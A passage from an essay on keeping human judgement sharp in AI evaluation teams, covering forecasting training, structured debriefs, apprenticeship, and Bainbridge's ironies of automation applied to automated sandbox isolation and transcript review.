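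Forecasting practice has the great advantage that people can check their answers against what happens. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped to lead, entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Chang and colleagues (2016) report that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years, compared with randomly assigned volunteers who had no training. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19, which is a small gain but took very little training time.

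An evaluation team can turn some of its judgements into forecasts. On the day a report goes out, each evaluator could write down the probability that another team will beat the score by a tenth within three months, or that someone will publish a way round the safeguards within 30 days of release. Results accumulate slowly, so the team should pool forecasts over a year before it draws conclusions about anybody. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 20 answers would get 14 or fewer right about one time in five, even if 80% was the right level of confidence.

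Case reviews have the largest measured effect of these methods. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that structured debriefs after a task improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with debriefs would outperform about 75% of those without. Most of the tasks had results that everyone could see, so the gain may be smaller where nobody knows the right answer. Hindsight is also a problem, because warning signs look obvious once people hear that a release went badly. The reviewer should therefore give participants only what the original staff knew, have them commit to a decision in writing, and then reveal the outcome.

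There appears to be no controlled trial of apprenticeship for judgements like these. The best argument for it is that learners who work beside an expert see which details the expert stops at, including some the expert wouldn't mention in an explanation. But apprentices learn bad judgement as readily as good. For example, a student of the typhoid doctor would have learned his habit of feeling patients' tongues. Learners should therefore spend time with at least two experts and ask about cases where the experts disagree.

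### What remains when software does the routine steps

Automating the routine steps prevents many errors, but it also changes the work left to people. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on factories and aircraft, describes how designers automate the parts they understand and leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a system that nearly always works and take over when something unusual happens. People cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and their skills fade without use, so they are least prepared when the hardest cases arise.

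Suppose a team of six sets up ten test environments a month, and software handles all but one in 100. The team will see slightly more than one exception a year, so each evaluator will deal with one about every five years. Before the software was introduced, each evaluator isolated a sandbox by hand about 20 times a year and knew what a normal one looked like. Kahneman and Klein cite experiments in which people became more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm was in charge, so the software's approval may also make evaluators less likely to notice an exception.

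Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. The same may now be true of evaluation teams. The people who can tell when a transcript has gone wrong learned to do so by reading hundreds of ordinary ones, and their successors may not have that practice. Red-teamers may also lose practice if they let a tool make every routine attempt.

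Her argument rests more on reasoning and examples than on measurement. Software has not yet taken over the exceptions, though one could object that it soon will. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. As long as people have to handle the exceptions, somebody has to maintain their ability to do so.

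Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is unsafe. For the isolation test, each evaluator could do one full setup a month by hand in a practice environment, sometimes with a planted fault. At half an hour each, this takes 36 hours a year for the team of six. On a sample of real tests, the software could also withhold its verdict until the evaluator has recorded their own. By Bainbridge's reasoning, evaluators need these exercises most when the software has gone a year without an error, because they will have had no other practice in that time. Managers may be tempted to drop the exercises at that point.
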